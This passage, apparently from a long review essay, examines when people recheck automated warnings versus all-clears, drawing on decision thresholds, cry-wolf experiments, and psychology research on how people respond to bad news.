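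The incident also shows how hard it can be to check a warning. Soviet radars could detect warheads only after they rose above the horizon, so an empty radar screen in the first minutes was weak evidence that no missiles were coming. Forden and colleagues estimate that radar alone gave leaders as much as 15 minutes to decide, and that the satellites were meant to extend this to perhaps 30. Waiting for radar to confirm or rule out an attack would have used up the extra time the satellites provided. Petrov also reasoned that nobody would start a war with only five missiles, a check he could make without waiting for radar.

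### Imperfect and slow checks

Most real checks can be wrong. In medicine, Pauker and Kassirer dealt with this by replacing the single break-even probability with two, as *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains. Below the lower one, a doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing. Testing is worthwhile only in between. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* gives formulas that include the cost of the test. If a check detects a share Se of hazards, clears a share Sp of safe cases, and costs k, they become:

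lower threshold = [(1 − Sp)c + k] / [(1 − Sp)c + Se(L − c)]

upper threshold = [Sp × c − k] / [Sp × c + (1 − Se)(L − c)]

Suppose that looking at the thermal images in the armour task took no time and gave the right answer 90% of the time. The thresholds would be 2.7% and 69.2%, so checking would help only if the chance of gunmen was between them. After "safe", the chance is 30%, and the check is worth about two seconds. After "danger", the chance is 70%, just above the upper threshold, so the check is worth nothing. Even if the images seemed to show an empty building, there would still be a 20.6% chance of gunmen, and the participant should still wear heavy armour.

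In the rare-hazard example, a free check that is 90% accurate would be worthless after either message. A check that is 99% accurate would be worth 7.5 after a warning and 0.16 after an all-clear. These figures assume that the check and the system make mistakes independently, so looking again at the same faulty sensor would be worth less.

People may also overrate their own checks. In Douer and Meyer's experiments, participants who were poor at a classification task gave too little weight to a system that was much better at it.

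Delay reduces the value of checking a warning much more than the value of checking an all-clear. Suppose a check in the rare-hazard example is perfect but slow, and 10% of hazards strike before it is finished. Following the warning immediately would have protected the person from those hazards, so each one adds 490 to the loss. The value of the check falls from 8.4 to 0.5. After an all-clear, the person would have been unprotected anyway, so the delay adds no danger, and the value falls only from 0.26 to 0.23. Someone who hears a smoke alarm can often avoid this problem by leaving the building first and then finding out whether there was a fire.

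### Protection that only partly works

L should include only the loss that protection can prevent. Less effective protection raises the break-even probability and can change which message is more worth checking. Suppose heavy armour had prevented only a quarter of the time lost to an injury. The preventable loss would be five seconds and the break-even probability would be 80%, so participants should have worn light armour after both messages. Checking would then be worth 0.3 seconds after "safe" and 0.7 seconds after "danger", the reverse of the original ranking. When doing nothing is best after either message, checking the danger warning is more valuable because it is more likely to reveal a case where protection would be worthwhile.

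### Not knowing the error rates

A person needs to know p to use any of these formulas, but Akash and colleagues did not tell participants how often the robot failed. This should not have affected the ranking much in the armour task. Anyone who knew that half of the buildings were dangerous, and assumed that the robot was better than chance and equally prone to both errors, would have more reason to check an all-clear than a warning, however accurate they thought the robot was.

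Mistakes matter more when the hazard is rare. Someone who hears that the system is "95% accurate" might assume that 95% of its warnings and 95% of its all-clears are correct. They would then value checking at 0.5 after a warning and 9.5 after an all-clear, when the true values are 8.4 and 0.26. Even if they weighed the consequences and their assumed chances perfectly, they could still check the wrong message because they overlooked how rare the hazard is.

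*Counting the Bandages* (2026) models how long workers spend checking AI output. In the model, workers check less when they believe the error rate is lower, whatever the true rate is. The paper cites an experiment in which researchers deliberately chose a consulting task that an AI handled badly. Consultants with access to the AI worked faster than a control group but were wrong more often.

Experience may not correct such beliefs. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates users who learn whether an AI system's answer is correct only when they verify it, and unverified use leaves them too optimistic. This is an assumption of the model, not a finding, but people can miss a warning's errors in a similar way. A driver who brakes after a collision warning may never know whether there would have been a crash.

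A message that discourages checking could leave people worse off than no message at all. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, prove that this cannot happen on average when there are only two possibilities, such as hazard and no hazard, and people know how reliable the advice is. The proof holds for a broad class of assumptions about the effort of checking, and it concerns the quality of the final decision, without subtracting that effort. The guarantee fails with three possibilities. In their example, a treatment greatly helps severely ill patients, slightly helps low-risk ones, and harms those with a third condition. There, advice can seem decisive enough to stop a doctor from ordering a test that would have improved the decision.

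People who distrust warnings have the most to gain from checking them. In *The boy who cried wolf*, Roulston and Smith adapt the forecasters' model to people who heed only a share q of warnings, which makes the average cost after a warning qc + (1 − q)pL. In the rare-hazard example, someone who heeds no warnings loses about 80.5 per warning, and a perfect check would save them 78.9. But someone who ignores warnings because they think nearly all are false will also see little point in checking.

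## Which message do people recheck when they can?

In most conditions of the armour task, people who doubted the robot could only think for longer. Other experimenters have let people look at the evidence again, usually with a penalty for doing so, and counted how often they rechecked after each message. Which message people recheck more depends heavily on how often each one is wrong. In one experiment where the messages were equally accurate, people rechecked all-clears more. When most warnings are false, people usually either recheck warnings more or ignore them.

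### When both messages are equally accurate

In a 2016 experiment, Wiczorek and Meyer showed 72 students in Israel blurry pictures for one second each (*Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*). Each picture contained nine digits, and the students had to decide whether one of them was a 3. An automated aid labelled each picture "target" or "no target". Students could answer at once or give up two points to see the picture for another three seconds. They gained ten points for a correct answer and lost ten for a wrong one.

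The researchers told some students that they were screening for cancer with an alarm system, which showed red and green cues. The others sorted tissue into types A and B with a "decision aid", which showed two shades of blue. Both versions used the same pictures and points.

Each student worked with one of three aids. The neutral aid had a PPV and an NPV of 80%. The false-alarm-prone aid had a PPV of 60% and an NPV of 80%, and the miss-prone aid had a PPV of 80% and an NPV of 60%.

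Students rechecked the all-clear ("no target" or "tissue B") significantly more often than the warning (F(1,66) = 16.75, p < .001). They also rechecked more when they thought they were screening for cancer (F = 4.23), and the increase was larger for all-clears than for warnings (F = 5.26).

The neutral aid provides the fairest comparison because checking was worth the same after either cue. Someone who followed either cue blindly would be wrong 20% of the time, and each error left them 20 points worse off than a correct answer. A perfect recheck would therefore save four points on average, minus the two points deducted for checking. Yet students rechecked the all-clear more often than the warning. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that people accept a warning that is right 80% of the time but find the same reliability too low for an all-clear, because missing a hazard seems worse to them than raising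 a false alarm.

However, students with the neutral aid also rechecked the all-clear more when they were only sorting tissue, where neither type was supposed to be dangerous. Wiczorek and Meyer had not expected this, and they think the images may be responsible. Only one kind of picture contained a 3, so students were still searching for a target. They may have disliked missing it even when it stood for nothing harmful.

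The images could also have caused the difference, even if students did not dislike misses. A student who spots a 3 has no need to look again, but one who sees no 3 may have overlooked it. Suppose that the first look reveals half of the 3s and never shows one that isn't there, and that the second look is perfect. After a "target" cue from the neutral aid, students would spot a 3 in 40% of cases and recheck the other 60%. After a "no target" cue, they would spot one in only 10% of cases. In the other 90%, the chance of a 3 would still be 11%, just enough to make a second look worth two points. Students who cared only about points would then recheck 90% of all-clears and 60% of warnings.

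This result is fragile, because students who spotted more than about 56% of the 3s would have no reason to recheck an all-clear that agreed with what they had seen. But it shows that people can have more reason to recheck one message than the other even when the payoffs are equal and the cues are equally accurate.

The pictures did not change with the cancer story, so the difficulty of spotting a 3 cannot explain the story's effect. That effect is better evidence that perceived risk leads people to recheck all-clears. But the colours, labels and name of the aid changed along with the story, and Wiczorek and Meyer do not report asking students how risky either version felt.

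The story also affected how often students rechecked, but only when the aid was prone to false alarms. Students using that aid often rechecked both cues when screening for cancer, and rechecked much less when sorting tissue. Wiczorek and Meyer connect this with earlier findings that false alarms can make people doubt all-clears as well as warnings. Their data support this explanation only weakly, because they found no significant evidence that the aid's type of error changed which cue students rechecked more.

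### The cry wolf effect

Most warnings of rare hazards are false, and people who have heard many false alarms tend to respond to later warnings slowly or not at all. Researchers call this the cry wolf effect. The danger is that people will also ignore a true warning.

Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, measured this effect with response times. Participants performed a tracking task while an automated detector occasionally warned them of a dangerous condition. Bonuses and penalties encouraged them to track accurately and respond quickly to warnings. They responded quickly when the PPV was high and mostly slowly when it was low. In between, response times fell into a quick group and a slow group. According to Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, most responses were quick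 at PPVs of 39% and above, and most were slow at 25%.

These slow responses are poor evidence that participants were checking the warnings carefully, because participants may have kept working on the tracking task before responding to a warning that was probably false. Getty and colleagues found that the participants' strategies were close to the best possible given the bonuses and penalties.

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) studied whether people responded at all to alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. According to Manzey and colleagues, most participants used a form of probability matching, responding to roughly the share of alarms they believed to be true. Only about 10% took an all-or-nothing approach, responding to every alarm when 75% were true or to none when 25% were true.

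Probability matching is a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. If 75% of alarms are true and both errors are equally bad, a person who responds to every alarm is right 75% of the time, while one who responds to a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time.

Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments, with 256 students in total, to see how people behave when they can check an alarm system's messages. The students worked in a simulated chemical plant, where the system showed a red light for containers it classified as faulty and a green light for the rest. They could send each container for rework or let it pass, gaining two points for a correct decision and losing two for a wrong one. At the same time, they did arithmetic to order chemicals and earned 1.5 points for each correct order.

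The system always detected 80% of the faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of the good ones. The researchers changed its predictive values only by changing how many containers were faulty:

| Faulty containers | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 98% |
| 18% | 30% | 93% |
| 33% | 50% | 86% |
| 54% | 70% | 72% |
| 81% | 90% | 41% |

Each student worked at one of these five levels. After the students had practiced on 100 containers, the researchers also showed them how many errors of each kind to expect, so not knowing the error rates cannot explain much of the results that follow.

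In the first experiment, 56 students had no way to check. By the second half, students whose warnings were correct 10% of the time responded to only about 16% of them, while those whose warnings were correct 70% or 90% of the time responded to almost all of them. Of the 35 students whose warnings were correct half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, 16 responded to some and ignored others, and three responded to nearly all.

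Ignoring warnings was reasonable here, since most were false and misses and false alarms carried the same penalty. It also left students more time for orders, and those whose warnings had low PPVs completed more of them. In a real plant, where a miss can do far more harm than a false alarm, the same strategy could be disastrous.

### What changes when people can check

In the second experiment, 80 new students could check a container by opening an image of the heat inside it, which always showed whether the container was faulty. Each check took about eight seconds, during which they could not work on orders.

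The cry wolf effect almost disappeared. Checking was the most common response to a warning at every positive predictive value (PPV, the share of warnings that are correct) from 10% to 70%. Of the 32 students with a PPV of 10% or 30%, only two ignored more than half of the warnings in the second half of the experiment. At a PPV of 90%, students mostly accepted warnings without checking.

As a result, students made better decisions when the warnings were less reliable. They responded correctly to 98% of warnings when only 10% of warnings were true (a PPV of 10%), but to only 82% when 70% were true, because at 70% they accepted more false alarms without checking them.

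Bliss's experiments had similar results. According to Wiczorek and Meyer, Bliss, Jeans and Prioux (1996) found that people verified most warnings from an unreliable system instead of ignoring them. In a 2003 review of his own experiments, Bliss found that 0% to 12% of participants gave all-or-nothing responses when they could check, compared with as many as 52% when they could not.

The students in Manzey and colleagues' second experiment also checked all-clears, but much more selectively. They checked almost none when the NPV was 98% and about 40% when it was 93%. Between those two levels, the share of wrong all-clears more than tripled, from 2% to 7%. Even at an NPV of 93%, students checked warnings far more often, since the PPV in that group was 30%.

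Checking so many false warnings was not always worth the time. With 5% of containers faulty, a student would see about 42 warnings per 100 containers, and only four would be true, a PPV of about 10%. Checking all 42 instead of ignoring them would gain at most 16 points. Students with PPVs of 50% or less completed about 14 fewer orders than similar groups in the first experiment, a loss of about 21 points, so at a PPV of 10% checking probably lost slightly more points than it gained. It was clearly worthwhile at a PPV of 50%, where it could gain more than 100 points.

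A third experiment, with 60 students, lengthened each check to about 14 seconds. This did little to bring back the cry wolf effect, since only three students ignored more than 80% of warnings. Students checked somewhat less, and the reduction was clearer for green lights than for warnings.

Adding another task had a larger effect. In the fourth experiment, 60 students could again check quickly but also had to manage the plant's coolant. With a PPV of 10%, students now ignored most warnings, and three of the 12 in that group ignored more than nine in ten. With a PPV of 30% or 50%, checking was still the most common response. Students checked only about 9% of all-clears with an NPV of 93%, compared with about 40% with one task fewer.

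The cry wolf effect can also persist when checking does more harm than good. In the doctoral dissertation *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, Schuler (2024) had 125 students act as drone operators. They used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a target while an automated aid reported whether four camera images contained a threat. They could see only one task at a time, so checking the images meant leaving the circle unattended.

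Students lost about four points in the tracking task each time they checked. A correct answer about the threat was worth at most five points, and a wrong one scored zero. With a PPV of 18%, checking a warning instead of ignoring it could therefore raise the threat score by less than one point on average. Schuler calculated that students would have scored best by never checking, with any of the five versions of the aid.

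Students partly learned this. Those with a PPV of 18% ignored 8% of warnings without checking in the first quarter of the experiment and 36% in the last. With a PPV of 33%, the figure rose from 5% to 28%. Both groups were still checking more than half of the warnings at the end. In *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, Wiczorek and Manzey weigh the harm to safety from ignoring unreliable alarms against the harm to productivity from checking all of them.

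### Why check a warning that is probably false?

The students in Manzey and colleagues' second experiment checked almost all warnings with a PPV of 10% and accepted most warnings with a PPV of 90%, although ignoring the first kind and accepting the second have the same 10% chance of being wrong. The scoring gave them no reason to treat the two differently, since both errors carried the same penalty.

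They may have disliked misses more than false alarms. Ignoring a true warning produces a miss, while accepting a false one only sends a good container for rework. The chemical plant story could have made misses seem dangerous, regardless of how the task scored them. The same dislike would explain why Wiczorek and Meyer's students rechecked all-clears, because trusting a wrong all-clear also produces a miss.

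But people may simply be reluctant to contradict a machine. Günzler and Manzey (2013), in *Asymmetries in Human Tolerance of Uncertainty in Interaction with Alarm Systems*, tested this with a low-risk monitoring task and a neutrally named "assistant system". Its cues were 90% correct for one group and 10% correct for the other. The group with mostly wrong cues put a lot of effort into checking them, and the other group did not. An earlier study with a riskier task and an "alarm system" had found almost exactly the same pattern. Günzler and Manzey conclude that people accept a small chance of error when following a cue, but not when contradicting it, even if little is at stake.

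Responses to unreliable all-clears support this explanation. Where 81% of the containers were faulty, 59% of green lights were wrong, so trusting one would more often than not produce a miss. A student who wanted to avoid misses without spending time checking could have sent every green-lit container for rework, but almost nobody in the second experiment did. Students either checked the green light or trusted it.

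However, reluctance to contradict a machine cannot explain why students using Wiczorek and Meyer's neutral aid rechecked all-clears more than warnings. The aid's two cues were equally accurate, and students answered both by clicking a button, so this reluctance should have affected both equally. The extra rechecking must have come from something else, such as a dislike of misses or the difficulty of being sure that a picture contained no 3.

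How much people dislike misses may also depend on what they are deciding. Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026), in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, found that people's preferences among warning signals best fit a rule of thumb that treats false alarms and misses alike. So people who try hard to avoid a miss when responding to a warning may not choose a system that produces fewer misses.

### Comparing rechecks of warnings and all-clears

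Schuler also combined results from earlier experiments in which people did two or more tasks at once. On average, people checked 59% of warnings and 35% of all-clears, but these figures come from only three publications for warnings and two for all-clears. The messages were also not matched for accuracy, so the averages cannot show that people are more suspicious of a warning than of an all-clear that is just as likely to be wrong.

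Schuler examined how checking changed with accuracy. When the share of warnings that were correct (the PPV) was ten percentage points lower, the share of warnings people checked was about five points higher. When the share of all-clears that were correct (the NPV) was ten points lower, the share of all-clears they checked was about nine points higher. This suggests that people are more sensitive to errors in all-clears, but the difference between the two increases could be due to chance (p = .08).

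By contrast, another of Schuler's estimates suggests that people demand slightly more accuracy from a warning than from an all-clear before they accept it unchecked. People switched from mostly checking warnings to mostly accepting them at a PPV of about 70%, but made the same switch for all-clears at an NPV of only about 60%. There are too few publications for either result to settle the question.

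The drone experiment is more useful because Schuler reports how often each group checked each message. In the last quarter, students whose warning system had a PPV of 18% and an NPV of 96% checked 59% of warnings and 33% of all-clears. Students whose system had a PPV of 67% and an NPV of 75% checked 44% of warnings and 55% of all-clears, even though the all-clears were more accurate. The scoring did not favour checking all-clears more often, because it penalised a miss no more than a false alarm.

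That reversal fits Wiczorek and Meyer's finding that people make extra checks on all-clears when the two messages are about equally accurate. Schuler's evidence is weaker than theirs, because each of Schuler's groups had only 25 students, who varied widely, and Schuler did not test whether the two rates differed.

The table below lists the groups for which it is clear how often people checked each message, or at least which message they checked more often. Getty and colleagues timed responses to warnings only, and the 1995 experiment by Bliss and colleagues also covered only responses to alarms, so neither study can be used to compare the two messages. Percentages in the last column are the shares of warnings and all-clears checked, in that order.

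| Study and group | PPV | NPV | Costs | Message checked more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiczorek and Meyer, neutral aid | 80% | 80% | Error: 20 points; recheck: 2 points | All-clear |
| Wiczorek and Meyer, miss-prone aid | 80% | 60% | Same | All-clear |
| Wiczorek and Meyer, false-alarm-prone aid | 60% | 80% | Same | Little difference |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | 10% | 98% | Error: 4 points; check: 8 seconds | Warning (almost all, almost none) |
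| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | 30% | 93% | Same | Warning (almost all, about 40%) |
| Manzey and colleagues, fourth experiment | 30% | 93% | Same, with an extra task | Warning (most common response, about 9%) |
| Schuler, last quarter | 18% | 96% | Error: up to 5 points; check: about 4 points | Warning (59%, 33%) |
| Schuler, last quarter | 33% | 92% | Same | Warning (54%, 37%) |
| Schuler, last quarter | 46% | 87% | Same | Little difference (65%, 66%) |
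| Schuler, last quarter | 57% | 82% | Same | Warning (40%, 31%) |
| Schuler, last quarter | 67% | 75% | Same | All-clear (44%, 55%) |

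## Why might a danger message itself prompt more thought, or less?

Error rates explain much of the difference in how often people recheck each message, but what the message means seems to matter too. In Wiczorek and Meyer's study, students rechecked the all-clear more often than the warning even when both messages were right 80% of the time.

Psychologists' findings about bad news suggest that a danger message could prompt either more thought or less. People pay more attention to bad news than to good news, and they examine it more critically when they don't want it to be true. But they can also believe claims of danger more readily than claims of safety, and they often take precautions against dangers they think unlikely. In nearly all of this research, the message came from a person, a document or a simple medical test, so the findings apply only indirectly to automated warnings.

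### Bad news attracts attention

Bad things affect people more strongly than good things, a pattern psychologists call negativity bias. *Bad Is Stronger Than Good* (Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues, 2001) reviews evidence for it in areas from marriage to memory. In one experiment, people watching videotaped evaluations by another person spent 56% of their viewing time on the negative evaluation and 44% on the positive one. In another, people who had bet on sports games came back about a week later to settle up and talked longer about their losing bets than their winning ones.

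Bad events are usually rarer than good ones, so people who think more about bad events might only be reacting to surprise. Abele (1985) tested this by varying whether events were good or bad separately from whether they were expected. People thought more about bad events and more about unexpected ones, and neither effect depended on the other. Taylor (1991), in *Asymmetrical Effects of Positive and Negative Events*, describes a similar experiment by Bohner and colleagues, in which bad outcomes prompted more reasoning about causes regardless of how probable they were. However, Hastie (1984) found that surprise increased such reasoning and undesirability did not, though Hastie attributed this to the materials used.

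If both effects carry over to warning systems, a warning of a rare hazard should get extra attention because it is both bad news and unexpected. In the armour task, half of the buildings were dangerous, so only the effect of bad news would apply. That effect should still have drawn more attention to the danger warning, yet people were slower to respond to the all-clear. Negativity bias alone therefore doesn't explain the Purdue result.

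Paying more attention to a threat might not predict a slower response. Baumeister and colleagues describe an experiment in which people usually spotted a threatening face in a group faster than a smiling one. They also describe work by Pratto and John (1991), who asked people to name the ink colour of printed words. People took longer when the word was a bad trait, such as "sadistic", than when it was a good one, such as "honest". They also remembered about twice as many bad words as good ones. Attention to the threat sped people up when they were looking for it, but slowed them down when it distracted them from another task.

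The delay in the ink experiment showed that the word "sadistic" had caught people's attention, not that they were checking whether anyone was sadistic. An alarm could also delay an operator who never looks at the evidence behind it.

Much of the other evidence has the same limitation. People who think about a lost bet know they lost and want to know why, but a danger warning may be false, so people have to work out whether to believe it. Taylor also notes that many of the experiments used descriptions of hypothetical people, and that researchers often cannot show that their bad events were as bad as their good events were good. Comparing equal sums of money won and lost avoids the second problem, but most experiments did not do this.

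A danger warning might make people better at telling good evidence from bad if it darkens their mood. Taylor cites experiments in which people in a sad mood found strong arguments persuasive and weak ones unpersuasive, while people in a good mood found both equally persuasive. However, the researchers set the mood before presenting the argument, whereas a warning would have to do both at once.

Thinking more about a warning does not always mean testing it more fairly. Taylor mainly argues that people react strongly to a bad event and then play it down. In a gambling experiment by Gilovich and Douglas (1986), losers used flukes to explain away their losses, while winners gave similar flukes little weight. A driver who thinks hard about a collision warning may likewise be looking for a reason to blame the sensor.

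### Unwelcome results face a harder test

In *Motivated Skepticism* (1992), Peter Ditto and David Lopez tested their idea that people ask for more evidence before accepting a conclusion they dislike than before accepting one they like. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* quotes a newspaper article in which the psychologist Dan Gilbert described the experiments.

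Ditto and Lopez told people they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put saliva on a test strip and waited to see whether it turned green. Some had learned that green meant they were healthy, and others that it meant they had the deficiency. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour, so everyone saw the same evidence, which was bad news for the first group and good news for the second.

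People who got a bad result took longer to decide that the test was finished and were more likely to retest themselves. In this experiment and a follow-up, people with bad results also rated the test as less accurate and thought of more irregularities in their recent lives that could have affected the result.

This is some of the best evidence that an unwelcome danger message gets more scrutiny, because it includes both decision time and actual retesting. The design also rules out loudness or brightness as the only reason people check danger messages, since the danger message here was a strip that did nothing, which is how an all-clear usually looks. Decision time is harder to interpret than retesting, because people may have kept watching the strip in the hope that it would turn green, without doubting how well it worked.

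In another of the experiments, people judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards with information about the student. Decision Science News recounts that if they disliked the student, they turned over a few cards and stopped. They needed less evidence to conclude that this student was unintelligent than to conclude that the student was clever. People can therefore give an unfavourable conclusion about someone else less scrutiny when it is the conclusion they prefer.

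People who test bad news harder may be defending themselves by rejecting it, or they may be examining it more carefully. A later experiment by Ditto and colleagues (1998) distinguished between these explanations by varying how reliable the enzyme test was said to be. People with good results paid little attention to the test's reliability. People with bad results accepted a reliable test about as readily as people with good results did, but doubted an unreliable one. By that measure, bad news made people judge the evidence more carefully.

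Renner, in *Biased Reasoning*, studied the question outside the laboratory, at public cholesterol screenings in Berlin. Participants first wrote down the level they expected. Staff then tested blood from a fingertip and gave them their real result. A reading above 200 mg/dl counted as bad news. The analysis covers 590 people who came to two screenings six months apart and rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how accurate they thought each result was.

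| First result | Expected | Unexpected |
|---|---|---|
| Good news | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| Bad news | 5.9 | 5.2 |

People doubted bad news only when they had not expected it. Surprise alone cannot explain this, because they did not significantly doubt unexpected good news. Dislike of bad news alone cannot explain it either, because people who expected a high reading accepted one almost as readily as others accepted a low one.

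The second screening let Renner test whether people noticed a discrepancy, since some had now received one good result and one bad one and so had a reason to doubt the latest. People whose second result was bad rated its accuracy 5.8 on average if it agreed with the first and 4.9 if it did not. People with unexpected good news were also less confident when the two results disagreed. Only those who had expected good news and received it were no less confident when the results disagreed.

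The doubts may have been reasonable. Anyone whose results fell on different sides of 200 could have had a level close to 200, where ordinary fluctuation can change the verdict. But that would have been equally true of the people who expected good news, and they did not take it into account. Renner inferred careful thinking from this sensitivity to inconsistent results, and did not time anyone or count rechecks. The evidence on unexpected good news is thin because only 45 people received it at the second screening.

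Renner suggests that people look closely at unexpected good news because a wrong result could lead them to stop protecting themselves. That is a reason to check an all-clear carefully, and the same fear of missing a threat may have led Wiczorek and Meyer's students to recheck "no target" cues.

Expectations also affect how people treat arguments. In experiments by Edwards and Smith (1996), people spent longer reading arguments that conflicted with their beliefs than compatible ones, thought about them more and judged them weaker. Participants in the armour task who were already inclined towards heavy armour may have hesitated over the all-clear because it conflicted with that inclination.

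### Claims of danger can be easier to believe

The people in these medical experiments were hearing about their own bodies, but when the danger is more general, people often find claims of danger more convincing than claims of safety. *Better Negative than Positive?* (Siegrist and Cvetkovich, 2001) reports three studies of how people judge research on health risks. People trusted results that indicated a risk more than results that indicated little risk, regardless of the source's credibility. The greater the indicated risk, the more confidence people had in the results. They also put more trust in animal tests suggesting that a food additive harms people than in tests suggesting that it is harmless.

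Some of this may be good reasoning. An experiment in which an additive poisons rats is evidence that it can do harm, while one in which the rats stay healthy leaves open whether it would harm people, or rats at a higher dose. The robot's thermal images had a similar asymmetry. It is less obvious why a larger reported risk should make a study more believable.

Fessler, Pisor and Navarrete (2014) argue in *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs* that natural selection should have made people quicker to believe reports of hazards than reports of benefits. Someone who disbelieves a true report that a plant is poisonous may die, while someone who believes a false one only misses a meal. Mistakes about reported benefits are not consistently worse in one direction.

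To test this, the researchers took ten facts and wrote each in two ways, one stressing a hazard and the other a benefit. For instance, "5% of people who do this get hurt" can become "95% of people who do this enjoy it unharmed". They advertised online for unpaid volunteers to join a study of how believable the news is, and presented the statements as news excerpts. The 202 people whose answers they analysed each saw one version of each fact and rated how likely it was to be true, from 1 to 7.

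The average rating was 4.74 for hazards and 4.34 for benefits (p < .0001). No single statement produced the difference. But both averages are close to the middle of the scale, so people were unsure about the hazards and only slightly less sceptical of them than of the benefits.

A later study, *Political Orientation Predicts Credulity Regarding Putative Hazards* (Fessler, Pisor and Holbrook, 2017), did not find a clear overall difference between responses to claims about hazards and claims about benefits. The researchers gave 472 Americans 16 statements, 14 of them false, including that kale absorbs a toxic metal from the soil (a hazard) and that carrots greatly improve eyesight (a benefit). They multiplied each person's belief in a statement by how large the person thought the hazard or benefit was, for a maximum score of 42. Hazards averaged 12.28 and benefits 11.96, a difference that could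 easily be chance (p = .31).

The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the later study compared different claims while the earlier one reworded the same facts. Still, the effect is evidently too weak to appear with every set of statements. In the later study, more conservative participants leaned further towards believing claims about hazards, and a second sample of 476 people showed the same association. But even with factors such as age and education included, the statistical models explained only about 1% of the variation in the first sample and 3% in the second, so a designer could not use politics to predict who will believe an alarm.

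Both studies also compared claims about hazards with claims about benefits, such as "Carrots improve your eyesight," whereas an all-clear only reports that nothing is wrong. Siegrist and Cvetkovich's comparison of "harmful" with "harmless" is much closer to the contrast between a warning and an all-clear.

Researchers also disagree about effort. Baumeister and colleagues argue that people process bad information more thoroughly. But according to Fessler and colleagues' 2014 paper, the psychologist Benjamin Hilbig found that people believe negative statements more, probably because such statements are easier to process and therefore feel truer. On that account, people would believe a danger warning partly because they had put less effort into processing it. Belief ratings cannot show which account is right, since someone can give a high rating after long thought or none.

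### Protection does not require belief

People can also act on a warning that they think is probably false. Randolph Nesse, a researcher in evolutionary medicine, calls the reason the smoke detector principle. His paper *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses* uses signal detection theory to analyse the body's defences. Pain, fever, vomiting and panic are unpleasant, but they protect people from things that could do much more harm. Like a home smoke alarm, a defence would miss real dangers if it never went off by mistake.

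Nesse (2004), in *What's Your Law?*, states this as a rule. An all-or-none defence, such as vomiting or panic, should occur whenever it does less harm than it can be expected to prevent. This is the same break-even rule that weather forecasters use.

If running from a noise does 1 unit of harm and an attack does 200, someone who runs from 100 noises, one of which is a predator, suffers 100 units of harm and avoids 200. Running every time is better than never running, although 99 of the flights were unnecessary. In *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry*, Nesse recalls not believing the calculations at first, because they showed that false alarms should vastly outnumber responses to real danger when a defence does little harm.

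The principle applies to emotions too. Nettle and Bateson (2012) suggest thinking of emotions as detectors that identify a kind of situation and trigger changes in body and mind that help deal with it. Fear would then be an internal alarm with its own threshold. An operator who hears a machine's warning may already be frightened enough to act on it, or may need more evidence before fear sets in.

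None of this requires the person to think the danger is real. Eiser and White, in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding*, give the example of deciding whether to go for a walk when it might rain. Carrying an umbrella is a minor nuisance, so a person can expect a dry afternoon and still take one.

People have less need to think about a warning when they can easily protect themselves. Someone who can step outside for a minute has little reason to spend five minutes working out whether the smoke alarm is right. The participants in the armour task may have reasoned this way when they accepted most of the robot's warnings.

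People can follow a warning just to be safe, without checking it, but following an all-clear means giving up protection. Fear of missing a threat can therefore make people accept warnings quickly and question all-clears, even if they pay close attention to both.

The principle is a theory about which defences work best on average, and it doesn't show how much thought people give a warning. It also applies less well when the protective action can itself do serious harm. Evacuating a hospital can harm patients, and a surgeon who operates on a tumour that isn't there injures someone needlessly. In those cases, the people responsible have good reason to check the warning before acting.

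### Whose danger is it?

Much of the apparent conflict between these findings disappears once we separate attention, belief and action. People can pay attention to a message, and even act on it, without believing it. In Renner's study, people with an unexpectedly high first reading trusted it less than any other group trusted theirs, yet 43% of them later reported a healthier diet. The figure was 24% among people who got a good reading they expected and 28% among those who got a good reading they did not expect. People with high readings may have had other reasons to eat better, but doubting the result did not stop many of them from acting on it.

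The experiments also measured different things and used different sources, as this table shows.

| Study | Source of the message | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditto and Lopez | Paper test strip, explained by researchers | Waited, and could retest | Bad news: longer waits, more retests |
| Renner | Blood analyser, with staff giving the result | Rated accuracy | Bad news doubted mainly when unexpected or inconsistent |
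| Siegrist and Cvetkovich | Scientific studies | Rated confidence | Danger trusted more than safety |
| Fessler and colleagues, 2014 | Statements presented as news excerpts | Rated truth | Hazards believed slightly more than benefits |
| Fessler and colleagues, 2017 | Written statements in an online survey | Rated truth and size | No clear overall difference |

Only Ditto and Lopez gave people a way to recheck the message and recorded whether they used it. Renner's study is the closest of the five to an automated warning because a machine produced the reading, but staff at a health screening gave people the result. Someone who doubts a smoke alarm is more likely to suspect that burnt toast set it off than that anyone is exaggerating, as they may suspect of a journalist when they doubt a news report.

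How carefully people check a danger message seems to depend a great deal on whether the danger is personal. Someone who reads that an additive is harmful can easily believe it and buy something else, but someone who learns that their own enzyme level is dangerous would much rather the test were wrong. This could be why people trusted reports of danger in Siegrist and Cvetkovich's studies but checked them more carefully in Ditto and Lopez's, although the tasks differed in too many other ways for the comparison to prove it.

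But people do not always think more about personal bad news. Baumeister and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who tend to repress unpleasant thoughts spent less time than usual on unflattering feedback about their personalities. They spent a long time on it only when they could not easily dismiss it. A warning that someone can switch off with one button may be similarly easy to dismiss.

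People who use automated warnings at work are usually being warned about a danger to someone else. Wiczorek and Meyer's students imagined screening other people for cancer. They rechecked the all-clear in case it had missed a tumour, but they had no personal reason to hope that the aid was wrong. A patient who received the same red cue about their own scan would have both motives, and might recheck the warning in the hope of disproving it.

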